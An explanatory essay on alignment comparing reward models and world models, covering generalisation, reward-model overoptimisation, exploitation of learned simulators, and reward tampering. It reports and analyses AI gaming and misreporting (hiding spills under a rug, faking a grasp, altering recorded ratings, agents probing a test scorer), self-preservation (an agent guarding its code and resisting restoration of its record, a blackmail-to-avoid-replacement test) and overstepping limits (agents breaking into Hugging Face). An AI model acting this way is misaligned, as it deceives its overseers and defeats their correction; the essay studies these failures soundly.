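Another reply is that the reward model and the world model should lose accuracy at roughly the same rate as situations become stranger. Nobody can write by hand a function that recognises a good outcome in every possible state of the world, so an agent that plans in complicated surroundings will need a learned reward model. That model will probably be the same sort of neural network as the world model, and engineers will train it with the same sort of supervised learning. If the reward model did break down, its scores would be close to noise, and the agent would behave incoherently instead of skilfully pursuing some alien goal.

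This is a reasonable starting assumption about accuracy, and anyone who thinks reward models are special has to explain why. One possible reason is that preference comparisons carry much less information than observed transitions, so a reward model would generalise less well than a world model even if their networks were identical.

The prediction of incoherence is weaker, because a robot can make coherent errors, such as hiding every spill under a rug.

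### Whether judging is easier than acting

Some people go further and expect evaluation to hold up better than the rest of an agent, because judging an outcome is easier than bringing one about. They have five reasons, some stronger than others.

Reward models are often tiny additions to a large network. If a language model represents a text as 4,096 numbers, a layer that turns them into a score needs only about 4,096 weights, while the network underneath has billions. This is good evidence that the network already represents much of what people's ratings depend on, but it doesn't guarantee that the layer uses the right features. Suppose every kitchen in training was either dry and tidy, with a rating of 10, or wet and messy, with a rating of 0. A layer that adds 10 points for dryness fits these ratings perfectly, but so does one that adds 10 for tidiness. If a tidy kitchen has a wet floor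 under a rug, the first layer gives it 0 and the second gives it 10.

Caution is also simpler with rewards than with dynamics. An agent that is unsure how good something is can assume that it is bad, whereas an agent that is unsure how the world works may have to explore before it can get anything done. Suppose five reward models score mopping 8, 8, 7, 8 and 9, and score a new solvent 10, 10, 9, 9 and 2. Both average 8, but an agent that compares the lowest scores will choose mopping. This only works if the models give different scores when they are wrong, and models fitted to the same photographs may not. A builder can apply similar caution to the dynamics by having the agent avoid actions whose effects several world models predict differently.

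A third reason comes from the theory of computation, where checking an answer is often easier than finding one. Checking a finished sudoku only requires looking at 27 rows, columns and boxes, while solving it may take a long search. Plans for a house are harder to check, because whether the solvent is a good idea depends on what it will do to the cork in five years and to anyone who breathes it in. According to MIRI's list, people likewise cannot tell whether an AI system's output will have good consequences just by inspecting it. Judging an outcome may well be easy given a complete description of it, but the world model has to produce that description.

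People also seldom mistake a bad outcome for a good one. Most of their troubles come from not knowing what they want or not being able to get it. But builders praised asbestos for decades because it resisted fire. They would presumably have judged it correctly if someone had described the whole outcome to them, including the lung disease. That supports the claim about complete descriptions, but the claim is little help to anyone who doesn't have one.

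The last reason, that small children know what they want long before they can get it, is true but doesn't carry over to reward models. A reward model has to match what someone else wants, so it can mispredict that person's ratings. A toddler who wants the bread knife isn't mispredicting anything, because the toddler's wants don't have to match anyone else's.

These five reasons mostly compare judging with acting, and acting well requires both predicting and searching for a plan. Even if they are all sound, they might show only that search is hard. They would not show whether a reward model holds up better than a world model, which doesn't act either.

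### One rug, three faults

Separating three errors that look the same to an observer clarifies what the two sides disagree about. Suppose three robots, one in a flat, one in a farmhouse and one in a hotel, each cover a spill with a rug.

In the flat, the reward model predicted that the owner would give the photograph a 9, but she found the rug hideous and gave the photograph a 3. Her new rating corrects the model's prediction.

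In the farmhouse, the reward model also predicted a 9, and the farmer gives it a 9 because the photograph doesn't show the spill. The model predicts his ratings accurately, but the ratings don't capture what he wants. Collecting a hundred more of them would make the model more certain without fixing this problem.

In the hotel, the reward model gives covering a spill with a rug a 2, as the manager would. But the robot runs on a policy that engineers trained earlier, in rooms without rugs, where mopping up a spill was the quickest way to get it out of the camera's view. The policy learned to get spills out of view. Because it doesn't use the reward model, more ratings would improve the reward model without changing the robot's behaviour.

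The reply about shared architecture applies to the flat, where it is a reason to expect a reward model to predict ratings in new houses about as well as a world model predicts floors. It doesn't solve the problem in the farmhouse, where a reward model that generalised perfectly would give high scores to every new way of hiding a spill. MIRI's list includes this as a separate problem. Human raters make regular, predictable errors, so the best prediction of their ratings includes those errors.

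A claim in the list also applies to the hotel. It says that training a system hard on an exact loss function doesn't necessarily give the system an internal copy of that function to pursue in other situations. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses the term "inner alignment" for the corresponding task of ensuring that models behave well for the right reasons, and not only in situations people can check.

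All three errors have counterparts in world models, so their existence alone does not set reward models apart. Wrongly predicting that cork dries quickly is like the error in the flat. The counterpart to the farmhouse error is a world model that learns from a moisture sensor so clogged with dust that it always reads "dry". The model predicts the readings perfectly, but more readings will not help it predict the actual moisture. A robot can also have an accurate world model that its policy does not use, just as the hotel robot does not use its reward model.

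The two kinds of model do differ in how their errors are discovered. A wet floor also swells boards and makes wheels slip, so other predictions will fail until somebody finds the clogged sensor, which they can do without asking anyone's opinion. The same signs would reveal the water under the farmer's rug, but not that he minds it, so somebody has to know that already or ask him. Asking him once would be enough, and a builder who knows that the photographs don't show everything can do it early.

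A policy that ignores an accurate world model will do worse at almost every task, so nearly any training will push it to use good predictions. But ignoring the reward model makes a policy worse only at what the reward model measures. If the hotel later trains its robot to climb stairs and dodge guests, the robot will get better at predicting stairs and guests but will still cover spills. This seems to be the strongest part of Yudkowsky's argument. It concerns what connects a model to an agent's behaviour, and has little to do with how accurately either model predicts.

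### New situations of the agent's own making

Part of the dispute arises because the two sides use "new situation" to mean different things. The optimists mean cases where the plan is new but familiar ideas are enough to evaluate it. People can have preferences about things they don't know how to do. For example, someone who has no idea how to make a plague can still be firmly against making one. A reward model that had learned people's opinions about outcomes might therefore correctly judge plans that none of them could have invented.

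The pessimists are thinking of a system that keeps learning without supervision. Like a scientific community, it produces ideas, keeps those that seem to work and builds on them. Over time it changes its surroundings, its options and the concepts it uses to describe them. People's taste for exploring presumably helped their ancestors get to know the land around them, but some people now satisfy it indoors with video games, which would have been hard to predict from watching only the ancestors.

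The cleaning robot could run into the same difficulty. Suppose its training predates any knowledge of germs, and every floor that people rated highly both looked clean and had few germs. The robot then learns about germs, which improves its world model. It can now distinguish the goal of a floor that looks clean from the goal of one that is nearly sterile, and it can consider soaking the kitchen in bleach every night. The old ratings fit both goals. A better world model can thus push a reward model off-distribution even if nothing in the house has changed.

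Both sides can therefore be right about their own cases, but they still disagree about whether people will keep up with the robot's discoveries. If the household hears about each discovery and rates the new options as they appear, the case resembles the house with cork floors, where ratings corrected the score for pine. If the robot makes discoveries faster than anyone can review them, the ratings will no longer cover everything it can do. We can learn a fair amount about the first possibility from experiments on systems that learn only under supervision, but rather little about the second.

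### Measurements so far

Some of the experiments described earlier tested reward models on new cases. ForeCritic, which picks the better of two programs, kept almost three quarters of its advantage over a coin toss when both programs were new to it. The reward models that Shen and colleagues trained on a single text environment did much worse in other environments. The difference may be mostly because ForeCritic's new programs came from familiar tasks, while the other environments were entirely unfamiliar. In both studies the labels came from recorded events or expert routes, so the figures measure errors like the one in the flat and not those caused by ratings that miss what people want.

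OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a March 2026 report, studies a case closer to the hotel example. It tests whether good conduct learned in training carries over to other situations. Midtraining is an extra stage of training that comes after a language model has learned from general text and before it practises particular tasks. The researchers began with a model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models, and made three versions. The first was trained on 230,000 documents, about 340 million tokens, in which fictional AI systems face a choice and do the right thing. The second was trained on the same number of documents in which the AI systems do the wrong thing. The third had no midtraining.

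All three versions then went through the same further training, which rewarded correct answers in mathematics, coding and related reasoning. OpenAI left out the usual safety training because it could have masked the effect of the documents. After training, the three versions scored similarly on tests of scientific knowledge and programming, so differences in ability are unlikely to explain differences in how they behaved.

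The test closest to the documents used multiple-choice questions about fictional AI systems with a chance to misbehave. As expected, the versions trained on good examples scored highest and those trained on bad examples scored lowest. The gaps were smaller than in an earlier study by Tice and others, which reported about 75% aligned answers after good examples and 60% after bad ones. The gaps were smaller still on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were a little further from the documents.

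The ranking did not hold in situations further from training. OpenAI ran seven tests of how the models behaved in conversation, including one built from real ChatGPT conversations that tend to elicit deception. The two versions that had read documents scored about the same on five of the tests. Good examples led to better conduct on a test in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, while bad examples led to better conduct on a test of concern for people's long-term wellbeing. Both versions did at least as well as the one that had read no documents, possibly because any reading about misbehaving AI makes the subject more prominent to the model.

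In the last set of tests, the models were given tasks to carry out, including coding problems they could pass only by cheating. The three versions did not differ significantly on average. The version with good examples did best on tests for falsifying logs and colluding with other agents, and worst on one that involved checking long documents.

In the study, a few hundred million tokens of stories had little effect on conduct outside stories, whether the stories showed good or bad behaviour. The view that good behaviour generalises poorly while abilities generalise well does not explain why the bad examples also failed to carry over. OpenAI calls the results preliminary and suggests that more data, other kinds of document or an earlier stage of training might work better. Each version was run only once, so some of the smaller reversals may be chance.

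One result is some evidence against the claim that training a model's abilities leaves its preferences unchanged. As the models practised mathematics, code and reasoning, their conduct improved on every conversational test except the one about blackmail, although that practice did not reward good conduct. Better reasoning may help a model work out what people want from it. It may also help a model recognise that it is being tested, and OpenAI recommends that future studies of midtraining control for this.

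The study measured how policies behaved and did not score a reward model or a world model on its own. Researchers could compare the two directly by starting both from the same network and training them on the same recordings from, say, fifty homes. One would learn to predict the state of the floor an hour later, and the other the householder's rating. Researchers would then test both in a hospital ward and record how much of its advantage over guessing each model kept, since the raw errors are in different units.

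Next the robot would work on the ward for a week with nobody rating it, while both models kept learning from any data that came in. If Yudkowsky is right, the world model should recover during that week and the reward model should not, whichever had lost more accuracy at the start. The researchers could then bring in raters and have half of them judge photographs and the other half inspect the floor by hand. If the reward model regained its accuracy on the photographs but still disagreed with the people who had inspected the floor, it would have the same problem as in the farmhouse, and more photographs would not fix it.

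## Searching for plans that score well

A cleaning robot can end up in an unfamiliar situation by accident or because its planner chose a plan that leads there. The planner compares many plans and picks the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the reward model or the world model is wrong about it, and a planner that compares more plans will come across more of these errors.

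### How picking the best inflates the score

Suppose the robot is comparing plans for the kitchen that are all equally good, with a true value of 0. Each plan's score contains a random error from a standard normal distribution, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single plan's score is right on average. But if the planner picks the highest of $n$ scores, the average error in the score of its choice is

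$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z \, n \, \varphi(z) \, \Phi(z)^{n-1} \, dz$$

where φ is the density of the normal distribution and Φ is the probability of an error below $z$. This comes to about 1.5 for 10 plans, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000.

The integral is the same whichever model made the errors. The world model may have predicted a drier floor than the robot will get, or the reward model may have overrated a damp one. If both models add independent errors of this size to every plan, the score of the best of 100 will be about 3.5 too high.

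Search still pays when the plans differ in quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which the true values $X$ and the errors $Z$ are independent and normal. If both average zero, the expected true value of a plan with score $\hat{x}$ is

$$E[X \mid \hat{x}] = \hat{x} \cdot \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

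If true value and scoring error have equal variances, a plan is worth on average half its score. When both variances are 1, the best-scoring of 100 plans scores about 3.5 and is worth about 1.8. The score overstates the plan's value, but the plan is still much better than one chosen at random, and searching further would find better plans on average.

Search does real harm when some errors are rare and large. Suppose the models score ordinary plans correctly, and the values of those plans follow a standard normal distribution, but one plan in a thousand scores 10 and is worth −5. The error could come from the world model, if the plan is to take a short cut through a wall, or from the reward model, if the plan is to cover a spill with a rug.

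| Plans compared | Average score of the chosen plan | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

The scores improve steadily as the planner compares more plans. The actual results are better with 100 plans than with 10, but with 1,000 the planner comes across at least one of the bad plans 63% of the time, and the robot would do better on average by choosing at random.

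### A world model under search

In the classic demonstration for world models, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play a level of the video game Doom in which the player dodges fireballs for as long as possible, up to 2,100 time steps (about a minute). They recorded 10,000 games played at random and fitted a world model that predicted the next compressed image and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside this model, without letting it play the actual game. Its reward was the number of steps it survived, which did not depend on human preferences.

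In early trials, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs disappear as they formed. These moves don't work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber point out that the controller could read all of the model's internal state, which made the model's flaws easier to find.

They reduced the problem by raising the model's temperature, which controls how random its predictions are. For each temperature, they trained a controller in the simulation and then tested it in 100 real games.

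| Temperature | Score in the simulation | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the two controllers that had looked nearly perfect in the simulation. At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat 820, the best score then on the game's public leaderboard.

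Temperature cured the problem by adding new randomness every time the controller plays, so a trick that worked once may fail the next time. The random errors in the earlier calculation are fixed, so a plan that the model overrates stays overrated however often the planner checks it. At the two highest temperatures, the simulation was also harder than the game, so the controllers scored lower in the simulation than in the game.

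The disappearing fireballs are clearer evidence of exploitation than the results at the lowest temperatures. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired whatever the controller did, so almost any behaviour would have earned a perfect score and the controller did not have to find a flaw. Ha and Schmidhuber also needed the real game to find the best temperature.

Recent work treats the problem as general. *AI Finds A Way* (August 2026) retells the Doom experiment and says that an agent trained in a world model "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Bhamidipaty and colleagues call exploitation essentially unavoidable when a model is imperfect. Wang, Zhang and colleagues' survey of 163 works, *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. It adds that a policy trained on imagined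 experience can keep the model's biases after engineers have removed the model.

### A reward model under search

Measuring the same effect in a reward model is harder, because someone has to judge how good each answer really is, and reliable human labels are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human evaluators with a "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from the InstructGPT project. They used it to label the higher-scoring answer in each of 100,000 pairs as the better one, and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked its answers with the gold model.

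They used two methods of optimisation: reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which the language model writes $n$ answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. To measure how far either method had moved the answers from those of the original policy, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical. For best-of-$n$ it has a simple formula:

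$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

The divergence is about 1.4 for 10 answers, 3.6 for 100 and 5.9 for 1,000. With $d$ for its square root, the curves that best fitted the gold scores were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, then fall. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, best-of-$n$ would reach a gold score of 0.83 with 10 answers, peak at 1.0 with about 150 and drop to 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it successfully predicted results for up to 60,000. The curve for reinforcement learning cannot be right for very small $d$, where its slope becomes infinite.

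The calculation with equally good plans helps explain why $d$ is a natural scale. The overestimates of 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2 are each about 1.3 times the corresponding value of $d$, so selecting on normal errors inflates a score roughly in proportion to $d$. Such errors can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy's, but they cannot make it fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

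Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores declined less as optimisation continued. More labels also helped once there were more than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger language model gained less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Only two sizes of language model were compared, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues caution that the curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate their reward models, which theirs could not.

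*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* extended the result in 2024 to methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning curve still fitted well when GPT-4's judgements replaced the gold score, and correcting for answer length did not remove the decline. The problem therefore persists without a separate reward model. By September 2026, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* could take the rise and fall as its starting point. It criticises earlier research for usually taking the proxy as given, without examining how much divergence the underlying preference data could support.

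The gold model also limits the original experiment. Because the gold model defines what counts as a good answer, the experiment measures only how badly a proxy predicts the gold model's labels. The experiment doesn't cover cases where the labels themselves fail to reflect what people want, as the farmer's ratings did when his photographs hid the spill.

### Ways to limit the damage

The usual remedies work for both models, which is some evidence that search affects them in the same way.

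One is to penalise uncertainty. MOPO, a method that Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020 for agents that learn from a fixed set of recordings, lowers the reward of any step whose outcome the world model is unsure about:

$$\tilde{r}(s, a) = \hat{r}(s, a) - \lambda\, u(s, a)$$

Here $u$ is the model's estimated uncertainty and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the predicted reward is 6 for going through the doorway, with an uncertainty of 0.5, and 9 for squeezing behind the sofa, with an uncertainty of 4. With λ at 1, the penalised rewards are 5.5 and 5, so the robot takes the doorway. If there is room behind the sofa, the robot will never find out. Bhamidipaty and colleagues describe this as a general drawback of such caution, which gives up exploration and generalisation in exchange for robustness. An engineer can subtract a similar penalty for doubtful verdicts, and for the reasons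 given in the last section, caution about rewards may sacrifice less than caution about dynamics.

Estimating uncertainty often requires an ensemble, a group of models fitted to the same task from different starting points. Averaging them also reduces the overestimate. With five reward models whose errors are independent, the best of 100 equally good plans looks 1.1 too good instead of 2.5. But if half the variance of each model's error is common to all five, the plan looks 1.9 too good, and adding more models would not bring that below about 1.8. Gao and colleagues suspect that reward models are substantially correlated, and give this as a reason their results might not apply to real evaluators.

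A third option is to limit divergence from a trusted policy, such as the language model before reinforcement learning or the people whose driving a robot recorded. If the errors are normal with standard deviation σ over the trusted policy's own plans, then no policy within a KL divergence of $K$ can have an average error above

$$\sigma\sqrt{2K}$$

The bound gives a rough idea of how much divergence the data can support. If four times as many labels halve σ, the builder can allow four times the divergence without raising the bound. But the bound assumes that the errors are normal, and the most damaging plans break that assumption. If the trusted policy covers a spill with a rug once in a thousand times, a new policy could do it 22% of the time, even with the divergence limited to 1.

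In reinforcement learning, engineers usually apply the limit as a penalty on divergence. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but did not raise the gold score, so it worked much like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend heavily on their training settings.

Builders can also collect fresh labels or transitions where the models disagree, as RENEW does for dynamics. Gao and colleagues estimate how much fresh labels could help in reinforcement learning. If engineers train a new reward model in each of $k$ rounds, and each round covers an equal share of the distance $d$, the final gold score is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single round. With α at 1 and β at 0.5, going a distance of 4 in one round gives a gold score of about 1.2, while four rounds of distance 1 give 4. These figures are calculated from the fitted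 curve, not measured in an experiment. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same from round to round, and it must fail at some point because it implies unlimited gains as the number of rounds grows.

A builder can also check the highest-scoring plans even when all the models agree, to find some of the errors they share.

### Asking people about imagined behaviour

ReQueST, the system in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019), collects both kinds of label before the agent acts. It first fits a world model to recorded behaviour. It then uses the world model to generate short sequences of events, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and an ensemble of reward models learns from the labels. This process repeats until the person is satisfied. The agent then plans with the world model and the reward models.

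ReQueST searches for four kinds of sequence: those on which the reward models disagree most, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. A planner would also search for the highest predicted reward, but ReQueST shows the resulting plans to a person, who can mark those that exploit the reward model as bad. These plans then become training data before they can do any harm.

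The sequences also have to make sense to the person. ReQueST therefore maximises

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $J$ measures how useful a label for the sequence τ would be and $p$ is its probability under the world model. A low λ allows informative but unrealistic sequences, and a high λ keeps them close to what the world model thinks can happen.

In one task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. During training it started in the corner opposite the trap and almost never came near it, but in the final test it started beside the trap. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without visiting any, and its agent never entered the trap. Agents trained on labels for real behaviour failed 75% of the time. Reddy and colleagues built this task so that unrealistic sequences would help. In a car-racing game, where training and test conditions were alike, sequences that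 strictly followed the world model worked best. All the labels came from programs with access to the true reward, so the experiments did not test how well people can judge imagined events.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, tested the idea with real users. In their method, DROPJ, a person drives a car inside the learned simulator for about five minutes, sometimes crashing on purpose. The system cuts the drives into clips and shows them in pairs. The person marks whether each clip is safe and, if both are, which is better. A preference based on safety counts for more in training than one based on something else, such as speed.

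The main advantage over ReQueST was a shorter wait for the user. ReQueST took over three minutes to compute each clip, so the user waited about four hours for its best model for the racing game. Letting the user drive also seemed to give better results, but the difference was only weakly significant (p = 0.06). Asking about safety clearly reduced the time the car spent on the grass, though the car also covered somewhat less distance.

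DROPJ's records also show how a faulty world model interferes with labelling. Some clips contained hallucinations, simulated events that could not happen on the track. When two people reviewed the same 600 pairs, both skipped 172 of them, because of hallucinations or because the choice was unclear. Where both answered, they disagreed on about 2% of the pairs that included an unsafe clip and 23% of the others. Skipping clips with hallucinations is reasonable, but hallucinations are most common where the world model is worst, so the reward model gets the fewest labels there.

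Wrong labels are more dangerous than missing ones. When Kazantzidis and colleagues corrupted answers about pairs with an unsafe clip, DROPJ tolerated error rates of up to about 10% but failed above 15%. It was much less affected when they corrupted 60% of the answers about pairs in which both cars stayed on the road.

A realistic but false clip may be the hardest kind to guard against. Suppose the robot's world model wrongly predicts that a new solvent will leave the cork floor shining, when the solvent will actually dissolve the cork. The householder sees a clip of a shining floor and approves. Her judgment of the clip is right. If the reward model scores only the resulting state, it learns that she likes shining floors, which is true, and correcting the world model later will solve the problem. If the reward model also takes the action as an input, as those in ReQueST and DROPJ do, it may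 learn that she likes the solvent, and that error can remain after the world model is corrected.

DROPJ's reward model also takes the world model's latent state as input, so an error in that state can make both the prediction and the score wrong. Wang and colleagues warn of such common-mode failures when prediction and scoring share representations and data. In one of DROPJ's tests, the car still drove well when either the road or the grass changed colour, but did much worse when both changed at once. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to detect grey road and green grass.

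### Finding out that a plan went wrong

Search exploits errors in a world model and a reward model in much the same way, but carrying out the plan affects the two models differently. When the robot hits a wall that its world model missed, retraining on the log corrects that error, so later searches can exploit only other flaws. Ha and Schmidhuber recommend repeating this cycle of acting, recording and retraining for tasks harder than Doom. In their experiment, playing the real game was enough to expose the controllers that had looked perfect in simulation, without anyone having to judge how they played.

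When the robot covers a spill with a rug, retraining on the log changes nothing, because the room matches the world model's prediction and the reward model still gives it a 9. Gao and colleagues could tell that their language models were getting worse only because the gold model also scored the answers. Engineers who train a system for real users have to pay people to do this checking, and those people have to be able to judge the results correctly. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball when it wasn't.

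Testing a world model by acting can be slow or dangerous. It also corrects mainly overestimates, because the planner seldom chooses a plan that the model underrates. Reward models have the same problem, since people who judge only what the robot does never see the good plans it rejected.

Inspecting the result, for instance by lifting the rug, is most useful for plans ranked near the top, because searching for high scores also favors plans whose scores are too high. A planner that searches widely enough may also find ways to tamper with the household's recorded ratings.

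## Connecting the evaluation to the agent's choices

An engineer can connect the same world model and reward model to a robot's choices in several ways, and the robot may behave quite differently under each. The cleaning robot, for example, has three options for a spill: mopping it up, covering it with a rug, or altering the household's recorded rating. Both models here predict accurately, and all the numbers run from 0 to 1.

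| Design | What the planner uses | Mop | Rug | Alter the record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded rating | The rating that the record will show | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 | Alters the record |
| Photograph | The present reward model's score for the predicted photograph | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 | Uses the rug |
| Floor | The predicted chance that the floor is clean | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | Mops |
| Veto | The predicted chance that a fully informed householder would object | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.95 | Only mopping passes a limit of 0.1 |

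Mopping scores 0.90 in the first three rows because it fails one time in ten. The rug nearly always produces a tidy photograph and a high rating. Altering the record also nearly always produces a high rating, but it leaves the spill visible to the camera. The world model's predictions for each plan are the same in every row, and only the quantity the planner uses changes.

### Maximising the recorded rating

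Textbook reinforcement learning defines the reward as outside the agent's control, but a robot in a real house may be able to change its reward, which is a number stored on a disk. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) gives the example of a game-playing agent that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. It adds that an agent whose reward comes from a person has an incentive to coerce or harm that person.

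Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study the problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent change its own inputs before they reach it. If the environment sends the observation $o^e_t$ and the agent takes the action $a_t$, the agent receives

$$o_t = d(a_t, o^e_t)$$

where $d$ is a program that the agent chooses as part of its action. For an agent whose observations include its reward, the obvious program replaces the reward with 1, the maximum.

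Let $P$ be the agent's probability that such a box exists, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if a box exists and it doesn't use it. Trying the box is worth at least $P$, even if the attempt earns nothing when there is no box. Leaving the box alone is worth at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even if the agent earns a perfect reward when there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, once

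$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If honest mopping earns 0.9 on average, the threshold is about 0.91, and if it earns 0.5, the threshold is 0.67. An agent that earns more from honest work needs to be surer that the box exists, but a robot that has once written to the file of ratings will be very sure.

Ring and Orseau also consider a prediction-seeking agent, which scores 1 whenever it correctly predicts its next observation and 0 otherwise. This agent also uses the box, to feed itself an easily predicted sequence. A knowledge-seeking agent, which looks for observations it can't predict, is the only one of their four agents that doesn't consistently use the box, because it can learn little about the rest of the environment from its own program. They call most of these results arguments rather than proofs.

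The prediction-seeking agent is vulnerable to tampering even though its score measures accuracy and involves nobody's preferences. Concerning preferences therefore can't be the only reason reward models are open to tampering. An ordinary world model doesn't corrupt its own data in this way because it doesn't choose actions. Tampering becomes attractive when a planner chooses actions to raise a measured number, whether that number measures approval or accuracy.

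In a second set-up, the environment can also rewrite the agent's code. Ring and Orseau argue that, under some simplifying conditions, the best reward-seeking agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to preserve its code. The reward-seeking agent can always set its reward to the maximum, so it can lose reward only if something changes the agent. Similarly, a robot that had given itself top marks would have a reason to stop the household from restoring the old record.

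### Whether the ratings stand for anything else

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a robot, however clever, could not learn from the ratings that they were only a way of telling it about the floor. If people send a large reward to show that something pleases them, the agent may conclude that sending the reward was what pleased them, and "no observation can refute that".

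*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a convenient notation for the two possibilities. The environment produces an inner reward $\check r$, and the agent sees only the observed reward

$$r = d_s(\check r)$$

where the function $d_s$ depends on the state of the world. As long as nobody interferes with the record, $d_s$ changes nothing and the two rewards are equal. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses, that its reward depends on the floor and that it depends on the number in the record. Both predict every past rating equally well, so by Bayes' rule the ratings leave the odds between them where they started.

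The robot could settle the question by altering the record once. If the number in the record is what counts, altering it will earn 0.99 a day from then on instead of 0.90. If the floor is what counts, the robot will lose one day's 0.90 and go back to mopping. With probability $p$ for the first hypothesis and $N$ days of work ahead, the test is worth trying if

$$0.09\,pN > 0.90\,(1 - p)$$

A probability of 1% is enough when a thousand days remain, but it has to be above 50% when only ten remain. If the robot reads its reward from the record, the test can have only one result, because a robot that writes 0.99 in the record will read 0.99.

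Cohen defends the argument in *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, setting out its six assumptions and discussing how each might fail.

| Assumption about a very advanced agent | How it might fail |
|---|---|
| It thinks of explanations for its surroundings at least as well as a person does | Critics think an agent may never ask where its reward comes from |
| It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | The agent is extremely cautious, or its designers keep it close to imitating people |
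| It has no strong built-in bias against the idea that the signal is the goal | The agent has only ever seen a toy world, such as a chessboard |
| It can test that idea cheaply | The agent cares only about the near future, or has stopped learning |
| If no theoretical argument rules out interfering with the reward, some plan will probably succeed | The agent and its operator are sealed off from the world while it works |
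| It can usually beat a less capable opponent | Nobody ever builds an agent that capable |

The first four assumptions explain why an agent would want to interfere with its reward, and the last two explain why it would succeed. The essay uses all six to argue that the chance of an existential catastrophe is above 35%. That figure is much less secure than the argument about signals because it also depends on guesses about politics, such as a 30% chance that every wealthy country will outlaw agents of this kind.

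Critics of the first assumption argue that training an agent with reward doesn't make the agent pursue reward. People avoid addictive drugs, for example, even when they know how rewarding the drugs would be. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, describes this as a person's learned values overruling the brain's built-in reward function. Cohen replies that some tasks can't be done well without pursuing reward. An agent that gets fifty tries at each of a series of unfamiliar video games has to form and test ideas about where the points come from, and will find the same strategy useful elsewhere. He adds that people are a poor comparison because many of their desires are innate.

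Cohen's reply shows that a capable agent must be able to investigate the source of its reward, but not that it will do so in the kitchen, where mopping already works. The objection applies to trained policies, like the hotel robot's, which learned to get spills out of the camera's view. It doesn't help the recorded-rating design, whose planner maximises the number in the record because an engineer built it to.

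How close such training comes to producing the recorded-rating design is an open question. *What Values May an AI Learn?* analyses a simplified chatbot whose critic learns to predict people's feedback from the system's internal estimates. The critic could learn to favour text that matches what the system believes, or text that matches what the user believes. The second rule is about as simple and predicts her feedback better, because she can't penalise a falsehood she doesn't notice. The argument is theoretical, and nobody has built the system in that form. The paper also acknowledges that today's language models start out by imitating human reasoning.

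Some evidence suggests that recent agents pay attention to how people score them. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that language models with more reinforcement learning were showing small but growing amounts of selfish and deceptive behaviour, but he expected companies to correct the dishonesty of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 fairly soon and without new ideas. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, and less to steal the answers.

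METR's finding makes it harder to argue that agents never reason about where their scores come from. It doesn't establish that a high score was their final goal. They could have had another goal and still reasoned about scoring, just as a student who wants to learn chemistry may also want to know how the examiner marks. These agents also have no separate planner that an engineer could inspect to see what it maximises.

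### Letting users adjust the reward

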